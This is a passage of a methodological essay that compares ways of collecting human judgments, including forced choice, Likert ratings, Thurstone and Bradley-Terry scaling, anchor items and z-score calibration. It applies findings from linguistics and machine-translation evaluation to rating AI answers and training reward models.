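| Measure | Undecided at first | Changed with the same raters | Changed with new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen pairs | 11 | 13 | 15 |
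| Likert scale | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| Random pairs with Thurstone model | 31 | 12 | 18 |
| Magnitude estimation, adjusted for each rater's average and spread | 35 | 15 | 21 |
| Magnitude estimation, unadjusted | 44 | 18 | 28 |
| Random pairs, simple win rates | 49 | 26 | 27 |

The measures differed clearly in how many pairs they left undecided, but the differences in how many verdicts changed were not statistically significant. Every change in the full data was between "undecided" and a significant difference, never from one winner to the other.

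When Langsford and colleagues reduced the number of raters, only the chosen pairs measure began to produce significant reversals. Their smallest samples had 30 people, or about eight judgments per pair. Chosen pairs produce a result even with so little data, and occasionally that result is in the wrong direction. The other measures were more likely to leave such a pair undecided.

The forced-choice results also contradicted the linguists' published judgments for 14 of the 150 contrasts, while the other measures did so for two at most. Some of these could be small real differences that only a sensitive measure can detect. Others may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted "equally acceptable" answers as votes for the other sentence. If 30% choose the expected sentence, 20% choose the other and 50% call them equal, the expected sentence can seem to have lost by 30% to 70%.

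In one case, the comparison itself seems to have affected people's judgments. They preferred "There are leaves green" to "There are leaves burnt" when they saw them together, but rated the *burnt* sentence higher when they saw each on its own. Langsford and colleagues suggest people noticed that only the last word differed, and that *green* goes with *leaves*. A linguist can guard against this by testing several pairs with the same structure, since few other sentences would have a similar association.

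### A common scale from random pairs

For the random pairs, the Thurstone model left 31 contrasts undecided, while simple win rates based on the same answers left 49. A sentence's win rate depends on which sentences it is compared with, so a mediocre sentence looks good if it happens to be paired with several terrible ones. The model corrects for this by estimating all the sentences' positions together.

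It assumes that each sentence has a typical acceptability, $\alpha$, which the whole language community shares. A rater's impression varies around that value from one occasion to the next. When a rater compares sentences A and B, the difference they perceive is

$$L = \alpha_A - \alpha_B + \text{noise}$$

where the noise follows a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, which can differ between raters. The rater also has a threshold, $C$. They choose A if $L$ is above $C$, choose B if it is below $-C$, and otherwise call the sentences equal. The chance that they choose A is therefore

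$$P(\text{A}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\alpha_A - \alpha_B - C}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

Two raters can perceive the same difference between two sentences and still disagree about whether one is better. Suppose sentence A is better than sentence B by 1 unit and the noise also has a spread of 1. A rater with a threshold of 0.5 chooses A 69% of the time, B 7% and "equal" 24%. A rater with a threshold of 1.5 has the same impressions but chooses "equal" 69% of the time.

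Without a tie option, $C$ is zero and the link between pairs is easier to see. If A beats B 69% of the time, A is about half a unit better. If B also beats D 69% of the time, A is about one unit better than D and should win 84% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with D. With enough overlapping comparisons, the model can place all 300 sentences on a common scale, although raters have seen only a fraction of the possible pairs. The Bradley-Terry model works in much the same way but uses a logistic curve instead of the bell curve.

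The resulting scores correlated at about 0.95 with the Likert scores, roughly what Langsford and colleagues got by repeating either measure with new people. The random pairs involved no scale, so this agreement suggests that the Likert scale's five buttons had not forced much structure on people's ratings. But the model needs preferences to be transitive (if A beats B and B beats D, then A should beat D), and researchers have observed violations in sentence judgments.

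The chosen pairs couldn't provide a common scale, because each sentence was compared only with its partner. AI preference labels have a similar gap, since a rater compares two answers about the jumper or two about a tax form, but never an answer about one with an answer about the other. The labels therefore contain no direct evidence about which prompt got the better answers, even though a reward model will score every answer. Results from comparisons between whole AI systems can be linked, because the same systems are compared on many prompts.

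### One judgment per pair

AI developers often collect a single judgment for each pair of answers, as do research teams. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), one annotator compared each of 30 pairs of texts on a five-level preference scale. When the same team collected ratings of single texts, three annotators rated each one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is an exception. Its dataset has 25 ratings for each answer it covers, along with several people's strong or weak preferences between answers.

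Since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, these labels are closer to Langsford and colleagues' chosen pairs than to the random ones. The comparison is probably sensitive, but some reversals occurred even with about eight judgments, and each label here rests on one. If 73% of raters would prefer A, a single rater will pick B 27% of the time, a majority of three about 18%, and a majority of five about 13%. Repeated judgments are expensive, and a reward model can average out many errors across similar pairs, so one label per pair may be a reasonable way to spend a training budget, though it is a poor basis for a claim about any particular pair.

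A comparison can also magnify differences that don't matter, as with the green leaves. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found the same problem in AI systems that judge recorded speech. One system usually gave a recording the same whole-number score with and without added silence, but when it compared the two versions directly, it chose the one with added silence only about 7% of the time. Another gave louder copies the same average score as the originals but chose the louder copy in 59% of comparisons. The comparisons revealed preferences that the scores had hidden, but loudness is not a good reason to call speech better. A developer who switches from ratings to comparisons should check whether the newly revealed preferences reflect differences that matter.

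Developers can add an option for raters to report that both answers are bad. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of synthetic voices in Indian languages, raters could choose either voice, "Both Good" or "Both Bad". After locking in that choice, they judged the pair on six specific qualities. The "Both Good" and "Both Bad" options would distinguish the two pairs of laundry answers. But a Bradley-Terry score depends only on differences between answers, so a developer who uses one has to report the share of "Both Bad" choices separately to keep that information.

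When raters can call a tie, their labels also depend on the threshold $C$. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an AI judge with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on about 100 pairs per language. When neither the judge nor the speaker called a tie, they agreed on the winner 88 to 93% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether there was a winner. Removing the tie option would only hide these disagreements.

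### When ratings and comparisons conflict

A developer who has ratings of single answers can turn them into preferences by treating the answer with the higher rating as the winner. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked whether this gives the same result as asking for a comparison. People rated answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time, from 1 to 7. People also compared the same answers in pairs, with the option to call them equal. For 500 pairs, the results were:

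| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie both times | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings, winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
| Winner in the ratings, tie in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two methods disagreed on about 59% of the pairs, but in most of those cases one method produced a tie. Ratings produce many ties because two answers that both get a 6 count as equal, even if the rater would have preferred one of them. Opposite winners were less common, but they still occurred in about a third of the cases where both methods produced a winner.

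Some of this disagreement would have occurred without any change of format. In a separate check, Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. With the same half credit, the ratings and comparisons in the table match 63% of the time. The two figures were calculated somewhat differently, but they suggest that switching formats caused little more disagreement than switching raters does.

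Differences between raters can't explain the inconsistency for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that both rated the answers and chose between them for 42,000 pairs. Its ratings and choices agreed only 42% of the time. Most answers got a 5 or a 6, so its ratings tied for 57% of pairs. Its ratings and choices favored opposite answers for only 9%.

The format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then compared Alpaca's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Unselected answers won 33.9% of the time, answers selected with the rating-trained model won 39.2%, and answers selected with the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When people rated the answers one at a time instead, the two gains were nearly equal,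 at 5 and 4.3 percentage points. A developer who trains on comparisons and evaluates only with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement.

The models in that experiment are long out of date, but newer studies still find an advantage for comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) looked at experts' aesthetic judgments. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92 when they compared items, and between 0.71 and 0.87 when they rated them. The experts also used the five-point rating scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons didn't remove such differences entirely, since some experts never called a tie and others called one for up to a quarter of pairs. The experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

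AI judges show a similar pattern. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers answers in 47 languages, they were up to 18% more accurate at identifying the better answer when they saw both together. Seeing both even helped them grade each answer correctly. In the lawyers' study by Yang and colleagues, comparisons also beat rubrics when AI judges replaced the lawyers. That result doesn't show how a single overall rating would have done. Rubrics also have the advantage of recording which criteria an answer failed.

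### Matching formats to purposes

A developer can combine formats, for instance by asking which answer is better and then whether each one is good enough to send to a user.

| Purpose | Suitable format | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether each answer meets a minimum standard | Yes/no question about each answer | Raters may draw the line in different places |
| Detect a small difference between two versions | Forced choice | Use several raters and many prompts, since small samples can name the wrong winner |
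| Find out how good single answers are | Likert scale with example answers | People use scales differently, and similar answers often get the same number |
| Collect finer scores for single answers | Slider or thermometer task | It takes longer and may add little once scores are averaged |
| Rank many items on a common scale | Overlapping comparisons with a Thurstone or Bradley-Terry model | Items that never meet, even indirectly, can't be placed on the same scale |
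| Train a reward model on the size of preferences | Comparison with a stated strength | "Much better" may mean different things to different raters |
| Find a winner and catch pairs of bad answers | Comparison with "both good" and "both bad" options | A score based on wins and losses discards the extra information |
| Measure how many times better one answer is | None of these | Magnitude estimation asks for ratios, but people's answers don't behave like ratios |

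## Putting raters on a common scale

A 5 from one rater may mean the same as a 3 from another. Linguists deal with this by giving all raters the same instructions and practice beforehand and adjusting the numbers afterwards.

### Running a rating session

The instructions at the start of the session should tell people to answer spontaneously. Pieper, Börner and Kiss explain in *Identifying Non-Cooperative Participation in Web-Based Elicitation of Acceptability Judgments* that linguists often ask how natural a sentence sounds, because people who see the word "acceptable" may start applying rules they learned at school.

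Six practice sentences follow, two at each of three levels of acceptability, to get people used to the scale. The test sentences then appear among at least twice as many fillers, sentences unrelated to the research question. Fillers make it harder for people to spot a pattern and answer by rule. They should range from perfectly natural to completely unacceptable, because people who see only a narrow range of quality may use the scale differently. Each person gets the sentences in a different random order and sees no more than one version of each test sentence.

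Some fillers can be anchor items, which are identical for every rater, and others can be checks. Control items are checks that a separate group of raters has already confirmed to be clearly good or clearly bad. One of Pieper and colleagues' bad German examples is "Max hat erzählt, dass Schwarzweißfilme er liebt", which puts "black-and-white films" before "he" and violates up to three constraints on word order. Attention items have a smaller fault near the end, as in "Ich hoffe, es nicht war Ben" ("I hope it not was Ben"), where the only problem is the position of *nicht*. A rater who accepts a bad control item is unable or unwilling to do the task, while one who catches the control items but misses the attention items is probably skimming.

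Deciding which raters have failed takes some thought, because no rating is strictly correct. Häussler and Juzek, in *Hot Topics Surrounding Acceptability Judgement Tasks*, give the example of "There music in the air is". On a seven-point scale, 1 and 2 are equally reasonable answers, and even a 3 might be all right, depending on the other sentences in the study. Researchers can therefore accept a range of answers, but a wider range lets through more raters who answer carelessly.

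Suppose a rater passes a check by choosing any of the three ratings at the correct end of a seven-point scale. Someone who clicks at random will pass each check 43% of the time. If raters must pass at least seven of eight checks, only about 1% of random clickers will qualify, compared with 94% of careful raters who pass each check 95% of the time. Häussler and Juzek report that up to 14.1% of the participants in their own studies were uncooperative, so these checks are worth the trouble.

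After excluding those people, the researcher standardises the remaining ratings, and this is where anchor items become useful.

### Standard sentences

Linguists don't have to invent new anchors for every study. *Standard items for English judgment studies* (Gerbrich, Schreier and Featherston, 2019) provides a set of sentences that covers the whole range of acceptability, with ratings established in advance. A scale like this might have "There is music in the air" at the top, "She closed quietly the door" in the middle and "There music in the air is" at the bottom.

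Standard sentences show how acceptable a construction is, as well as whether it is better or worse than another. One German experiment compared two constructions with five standard items, labelled A to E. Both constructions improved when the researchers chose more suitable verbs, but comparison with the standard items showed that they were still marginally acceptable at best. A researcher who looked only at the improvement might have concluded that the right verb made them fully acceptable.

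In *Standardized fillers for gradient benchmarking in acceptability judgment*, Schiele (2026) presented a new set of German filler sentences developed over several experiments. Since every experiment can include the same sentences, researchers can compare results from different studies and adjust for differences between raters.

### Where z-scores go wrong

A common adjustment is the z-score:

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

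Here $x$ is a rating, $m$ is the average of that rater's ratings, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those ratings, a measure of how spread out they are. The z-score is how many standard deviations the rating is above or below the rater's average.

Suppose raters A and B judge the same three items. A gives them 2, 3 and 4, and B gives them 5, 6 and 7. Both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so subtracting each rater's mean gives both raters z-scores of −1, 0 and 1. This correctly removes B's leniency.

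Rater C is no more lenient than A but judges three different, better items, and also gives 5, 6 and 7. The z-scores are again −1, 0 and 1, so the adjustment has erased a real difference in quality.

Anchor items can distinguish B from C. Suppose all three raters also judge the same set of anchors, and their average ratings for the anchors are 3, 6 and 3. Subtracting each rater's anchor average gives the right result in both cases:

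| Rater | Items | Ratings | z-scores | Anchor average | Ratings minus anchor average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First set | 2, 3, 4 | −1, 0, 1 | 3 | −1, 0, 1 |
| B | First set | 5, 6, 7 | −1, 0, 1 | 6 | −1, 0, 1 |
| C | Second set, which is better | 5, 6, 7 | −1, 0, 1 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 |

Subtraction corrects only for how high or low a rater's scores are overall. Suppose three anchors have typical ratings of 2, 4 and 6, and rater D gives them 3, 4 and 5. D's average is the same as a typical rater's, so subtraction doesn't correct for D using only half of the usual range. The researcher can fix this by computing z-scores with the average and standard deviation of D's anchor ratings. A 5 from D then gets a score of 1, the same as a 6 from a typical rater.

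Neither method can recover differences that a rater never recorded. Rater B gives ordinary items a 6, so excellent and good items may both get a 7.

If each rater judges hundreds of items drawn at random from the same pool, the raters' sets will be about equally good on average, so ordinary z-scores will work reasonably well. Rater C's problem is more serious when raters have to judge different material, for example because they speak different languages.

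### Lessons from machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have faced this same problem. Someone who judges translations from Hindi usually can't judge translations from Georgian, so a difference in average scores could come from the translations or from the raters.

Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, calibrated scores using English, the one language that all their raters knew. Professional translators scored translations between English and 14 other languages from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the meaning. Every translator also scored 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each with a machine translation and a human translation of the same text. Earlier raters had agreed on scores for these pairs. If the agreed average was 3.0 and a rater's average was 3.2, 0.2 would be subtracted from that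 rater's other scores. For the final results, the researchers made one such adjustment for each language pair.

Before the adjustment, translations from Hindi into English averaged 4.94 and translations from Portuguese averaged 4.61. Afterwards, the averages were 4.64 and 4.65, which is more plausible because Portuguese is closer to English and the system had much more Portuguese training data. Across all the languages, the correlation between the human scores and an automatic measure of translation quality rose from 0.80 to 0.85.

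The evidence is encouraging but indirect. Licht and colleagues had no true score to compare the results with, and they have a low opinion of the automatic measure. They also chose this adjustment after trying several others. A version that used human translations as a second fixed point, to correct for how much of the scale raters used, did slightly worse than the simple shift.

Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied anchors that matched the real task more closely. At the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), 8 to 17 raters for each of six language pairs scored a shared set of about 100 translated segments on a slider from 0 to 100. They then scored other translations.

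The raters used the slider very differently. One English–Japanese rater never went below 52, although most of the others gave some scores below 25. Another placed nearly all scores close to three of the marks on the slider, and a third used only five values, from 83 to 87. Standardisation can shift or stretch a rater's scores, but it can't increase the number of distinct values the rater used.

Rescaling the scores also can't make raters agree about which translations are better. For English–Japanese, the median rank correlation between two raters was only 0.25, where 1 would mean they put the segments in the same order. Subtracting a constant or stretching the scale leaves each rater's order unchanged, so the correlation would still be 0.25.

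Knowles and Lo did find a good reason to take averages from the shared set. The WMT organisers had sometimes calculated z-scores separately for each batch of 100 to 200 segments. If a rater gave the same score to two translations in different batches, the one in the better batch would get a lower z-score. This is rater C's problem again, but within one person's scores. In the worst case, the rank correlation between a rater's original scores and their z-scores dropped to 0.76. A fixed set of anchors avoids this because the same average applies to every batch.

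The share of a rater's work spent on anchors depends on how many segments that person scores. The median English–Chinese rater scored 3,600 segments after the shared set, so 100 anchors made up less than 3% of the work. The median English–Japanese rater scored 800 after it, so the share was 11%.

### Estimating severity with a statistical model

A researcher can also estimate raters' leniency and the items' quality together. A typical model treats each rating as the result of an underlying impression that falls between two thresholds:

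$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t_k - q - b)}}$$

Here $q$ is the item's quality, $b$ is the rater's leniency, and $t_k$ is the threshold between ratings $k$ and $k+1$. Suppose an item has quality 0 and the threshold between 4 and 5 is 0.5. A rater of average leniency, with $b = 0$, gives the item a 5 or higher 38% of the time. A lenient rater with $b = 1.5$ does so 73% of the time.

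In *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* (2023), Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues recommend models of this family for calculating items' typical ratings. A researcher could use one to establish the anchors' values. "Mixed effects" means, among other things, that the model treats raters as a sample from a population. If someone has rated only three items and liked them all, the model attributes some of this to chance and estimates a smaller $b$ than the raw average would suggest.

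The model still requires some overlap in the items that raters judge. If A and C rate completely different sets, C's higher ratings could reflect a higher $q$ or a higher $b$, and the ratings alone can't distinguish the two. Anchor items can link the sets, and so can a fourth rater who judges some items from each, since that person can be compared with both A and C.

Some evaluations already include this overlap. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two different people annotated each segment in separate rounds, after training and with written guidelines. If such pairings connect all the raters, directly or through other raters, an analyst can estimate differences in severity without a separate anchor set.

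For AI answers, $q$ would be the quality of an answer to a particular prompt. The simple model assumes that a lenient rater is equally lenient about everything. A more complex model could give each rater their own thresholds, or different values of $b$ for, say, accuracy and tone, but estimating these would require more ratings from each person.

### Ratings that shift along the way

Anchors at the start of a session are enough only if raters keep using the scale the same way. Knowles and Lo found that most raters' score distributions looked similar on the shared set and in their later work. But ratings can shift in several ways.

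WMT's organisers observed that judges adapt their use of the rating scale to the general quality of the translations they see. An AI developer could easily miss this effect, because if answers improve over a year and raters raise their expectations just as quickly, average ratings will stay flat. Mixing in last year's anchor answers would reveal the change, because raters would score them lower than before.

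A few bad items can also affect the ratings of nearby items. As a quality check, WMT's organisers had some raters score a document twice, once with some of its sentences deliberately garbled. Knowles and Lo found that unaltered sentences scored an average of 1.9 points lower out of 100 when they followed a garbled sentence than they did in the normal version. Those that came before any garbled sentence scored 0.26 points higher. The effect is small, and it didn't appear in the English–Japanese scores or in the previous year's data. Still, terrible answers inserted as attention checks may lower the scores of the answers that follow.

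People can also get used to a bad sentence and rate it higher after seeing it repeatedly, which linguists call satiation. William Snyder demonstrated this experimentally in 2000 for several kinds of English question, but later experiments gave conflicting results, including the small experiments in which Sprouse found no significant rise. *A Meta-analysis of syntactic satiation in extraction from islands* (Lu, Frank and Degen, 2024) combined 25 experiments on seven types of question. Ratings reliably rose with repetition for six types, though at different rates. Those six included questions like "Who does Mary think that likes John?" and "Who does John wonder whether Mary likes?" There was no evidence of a rise for the seventh type, such as "How many did John buy books?"

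Lu and colleagues also found signs of publication bias for two of the six types, including the *whether* type. Experiments that found no effect may have gone unpublished, so the real increases for those types could be smaller than the published ones.

Satiation complicates the use of anchors to detect drift. Suppose a rater gives "Who does Mary think that likes John?" a 4 at the start of a long session and a similar sentence a 5 at the end. The rater may have become more lenient about everything, which Pieper and colleagues say can happen, or may have got used to that construction. If several unrelated anchors all rise by a point, general leniency is more likely.

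Raters of AI answers might similarly get used to a model's stock phrases, or grow tired of them. The sentence experiments can't predict which, but a developer can check by having people rate similar answers early and late in a session.

Ratings can also move towards the middle of the scale after a long text, as in the experiments that Lappin reviews, and averages may not show this. If three anchors normally rated 2, 4 and 6 are rated 3, 4 and 5 after a long conversation, their average is still 4. A developer therefore has to check the spread of the anchors' ratings as well, and show the anchors after conversations as long as those in the real task.

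### Could sentence ratings correct ratings of AI answers?

All of these methods use anchors that resemble the items under study. Using people's sentence ratings to correct their ratings of AI answers is more ambitious.

Survey researchers do something comparable with anchoring vignettes, a method that the political scientist Gary King and colleagues set out in 2004. For example, a survey might ask people to rate their own health and that of a fictional man who gets out of breath on the stairs. If one respondent calls him "fairly healthy" and another calls him "unhealthy", the researchers can take this difference into account when they compare the two respondents' ratings of their own health.

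The correction assumes that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves, and that everyone understands the vignettes the same way. Both assumptions could fail if sentences replaced the vignettes.

The first assumption holds only if someone who rates sentences a point too generously also rates AI answers about a point too generously. There is no strong reason to expect this. A copy editor might be strict about word order but lenient about an answer that leaves out an option, while an engineer might be the opposite.

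No published study appears to test this directly by having the same people rate both sentences and AI answers and checking whether the sentence ratings improve the answer scores. The nearest evidence comes from translation. Licht and colleagues had raters compare two English texts in the calibration task, and an English text with one in another language in the real task. The researchers acknowledged this difference and assumed that people would apply the same standards to both tasks. But in both tasks, raters judged meaning on the same five-point scale. Judging how natural a sentence is has much less in common with judging how useful an answer is.

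A little algebra shows how closely the two kinds of generosity would have to match. Let $a$ be how far a rater's sentence ratings are above or below the average rater's, and let $b$ be the same thing for AI answers. Suppose both vary equally between raters, with variance $\sigma^2$, and have a correlation of $\rho$. Without a correction, the differences in generosity about AI answers have a variance of $\sigma^2$. If the developer subtracts $a$ from each rater's scores, the remaining variance is

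$$\mathrm{Var}(b - a) = 2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if the correlation is above 0.5. Below 0.5, subtracting the sentence ratings makes raters less comparable.

The developer could instead subtract only part of $a$. If the correlation is known, the best choice is to subtract $\rho a$, which leaves a variance of $\sigma^2(1 - \rho^2)$:

| Correlation between the two kinds of generosity | Variance left after the full correction | Variance left after the best partial correction |
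|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 140% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 36% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Even if a study found a real correlation of 0.3, therefore, the full correction would do harm, and the partial correction would remove only 9% of the variance. These figures also assume that the developer knows $a$ exactly. Errors in an estimate from a handful of sentences would make both corrections less effective.

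The second assumption, that everyone sees the anchors alike, can fail when raters speak different dialects. Suppose three anchor sentences have typical ratings of 2, 4 and 6. One rater gives them 3, 5 and 7. Another gives them 2, 7 and 6, because the middle sentence is normal in their dialect of English. Both averages are a point higher than usual, so a correction based on averages would lower both raters' scores for AI answers by a point, even though only the first rater has shown any general leniency.

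Looking at each anchor separately would show the difference, and Schiele includes dialect and language proficiency among the things that standard sentences can reveal. A developer could then drop the unusual sentence for that rater. But speakers often disagree about sentences with intermediate ratings, and a set without them would show little about how people use the middle of the scale.

A proper test would be fairly cheap. A developer could have 50 people rate a set of standard sentences and the same 100 AI answers, then use half of the answers to estimate how closely severity on the sentences correlates with severity on the answers. Applying the correction to the other half would show whether it reduces the differences between raters. A useful comparison would be a correction based on the first half of the answers alone. If a few minutes of rating answers measures a person's severity better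 than a few minutes of rating sentences, there is no reason to use the sentences.

### Anchors made of AI answers

Using graded AI answers as anchors avoids the largest assumption, because people rate them in the same task. For the question about red wine on a wool jumper, a developer might use an answer that recommends cold water and mild detergent, one that only says to visit a dry cleaner, and one that recommends chlorine bleach. A panel would rate these answers in advance. The developer would need many such sets to cover different topics.

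| | Standard sentences | Graded AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the real task | Low, unless raters are judging language | High |
| Time per anchor | Usually a few seconds | Often a minute or more |
| Establishing typical ratings | Linguists have done this for English and German | The developer has to organise a panel |
| Reasons why raters may see an anchor differently | Dialect or limited proficiency | Different knowledge, or different views on matters such as length |
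| Keeping the set useful | The sentences should last for years | The developer has to add better answers as models improve |

Licht and colleagues chose calibration items on which earlier raters had agreed, which makes the typical scores trustworthy. But if a developer uses only AI answers on which everyone agrees as anchors, the anchors may be mostly easy cases. Two raters could give them identical scores and still differ in how strictly they judge an answer that is helpful but slightly misleading. Knowles and Lo make the related point that selecting raters who agree with each other can remove legitimate differences of opinion along with errors.

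When raters state how much better one response is than another, the anchors should be pairs of responses, because the developer mainly needs to know how large a difference each rater calls "much better". Suppose a panel has judged ten pairs and usually called the winner "slightly better". A rater who answers "much better" for eight of them has a low threshold, and the developer can treat that rater's "much better" as weaker evidence of a large gap.

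AI answers also make better attention checks. Häussler and Juzek warn that experienced cheaters look out for trick questions, so a check works only if it looks like the rest of the task. A lone ungrammatical sentence among long AI answers would be easy to spot. Following Pieper and colleagues, a developer could hide the fault in a good answer, for example by ending the one about the jumper with a line that says to dry it on the hottest setting.

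Standard sentences are still a sensible choice when raters are judging language, such as whether a translation or a chatbot's reply sounds natural, because they then test much the same quality as the task. A developer can also use them to screen applicants for rating work in a particular language. Someone who consistently prefers "There music in the air is" to "There is music in the air" probably doesn't know English well enough or isn't reading the sentences. The developer can conclude this without assuming anything about the rater's severity.

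## Testing whether a judgment is stable and shared

Putting raters on a common scale makes their numbers comparable, but it doesn't show whether a rater would give the same answer next week or whether other raters would agree. A developer can test the first by sending some items back to the same raters, and the second by having several raters judge each item.

### Asking the same people and different people

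Suppose raters choose between two AI answers, A and B, and 70% of all choices go to A. Two raters picked at random will then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Very different groups of raters could produce this result:

| Raters | Agreement when the same rater judges twice | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with a chance of 0.7 | 58% | 58% |
| Half pick A with a chance of 0.9, half with a chance of 0.5 | 66% | 58% |
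| 70% always pick A, and 30% always pick B | 100% | 58% |

If $p$ is a rater's chance of picking A, the difference between the two kinds of agreement is

$$\text{same-rater agreement} - \text{between-rater agreement} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of $p$ across raters. If there is no difference, everyone leans the same way to the same degree, and the disagreement comes from wavering. A large difference means that people want different things, so collecting more votes will only measure the split more precisely.

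Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and in a later session if possible. Repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each would cost $250. Their suggestion that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one rater's consistency seems optimistic. If a rater makes the same choice on 14 of 20 repeated items, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so they could be fairly reliable or no better than chance. The repeats are more useful when pooled across raters, for example to compare the consistency of "slightly better" and "much better" labels.

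The developer should choose the repeated items at random, because picking ones that look doubtful would make raters seem less stable than they are. The developer should also swap the positions of the two answers on the repeat, because otherwise a rater who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

### Preferences three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people to compare AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, a language model wrote one answer using entries from the person's memory profile and another without them. Participants chose from "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

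| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The stronger preferences were more stable in this sample, but the sample is too small to establish that they are more stable in general. If both kinds of preference were equally stable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six. A study would need roughly 150 repeats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. It would probably need more, because judgments from the same person are not fully independent.

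The pairs were also unusual because the researchers had used an AI evaluator to select ones with large differences that came from the memories. People may be less consistent about answers that are more alike. Each person judged answers that drew on their own life, so nobody else could sensibly judge the same pairs. The results are therefore only about stability and can't show whether a preference is shared.

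### What the repeat rates imply

A repeat rate of 58.6% sounds close to coin-tossing, but it understates how firmly people lean, because either of the two judgments could be the uncharacteristic one. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with chance $p$ each time, independently. The two judgments match if both go to the favourite or both go to the other answer:

$$P(\text{match}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

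Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2P(\text{match}) - 1}}{2}$$

For the "slightly better" preferences, $p$ is about 0.71, and for the "much better" ones it is about 0.85. The uncertainty is large. The 95% intervals for the repeat rates correspond to values of $p$ from 0.50 to 0.85 for "slightly" and from 0.72 to 0.91 for "much".

The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer, since memory would make them look more consistent than they are, and that their leaning hasn't changed in three days. It also assumes that $p$ is the same for every pair with the same label. Suppose people are certain about half of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest. Their judgments will match 75% of the time and the average $p$ is 0.75, but the formula gives 0.85.

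The formula also ignores ties, although the scale offered "about the same". The researchers counted only repeats that favoured the same answer, so a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted against stability just as a reversal did. For example, a person might choose A 67% of the time, B 13% and "about the same" 20%. If they choose a winner the first time, they will choose the same one again 58% of the time, and the formula gives a $p$ of about 0.7. Yet when they choose a winner, it is A 84% of the time. Reports of repeat rates should therefore count reversals and moves to a tie separately.

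A reward model's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on people's clear preferences as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%. But a model that always predicted a person's usual favourite would be right with probability $p$, about 85% of the time, because its predictions wouldn't vary the way the person's choices do.

The repeat rate is still the right figure for a developer who has one label and wants to know how likely a second judgment is to match it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, repeat rates of 58.6% and 73.9% correspond to score differences of about 0.3 and 1.0. The values of $p$ correspond to differences of about 0.9 and 1.7, which describe the person's underlying preference when we know which answer they usually favour.

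### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels don't reflect a preference. They draw on survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in the 1960s that many people's answers to the same political questions, asked at different times, were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

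A constructed preference is one that a person works out on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Asked whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, an AI gave a noncommittal answer, which one rater scored 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The rater may have been thinking about balance the first time and evasiveness the second. Unlike a non-attitude, a judgment like this still contains information about what the person values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A.

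They analysed two existing datasets to find out how common unstable judgments are. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people talk to language models and score the answers. Researchers still use these scores to adapt models to individual users, as in *PRISM-X* (2026), but this makes sense only if the users' preferences are reasonably stable. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had people rate how harmful various requests to an AI system were.

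| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Answers from 21 language models in live conversations | 150 prompts |
| Raters | 1,500 people from 75 countries | 100 people, who each rated every prompt |
| Scale | Slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100 | 0 to 100, with an example at each end |
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
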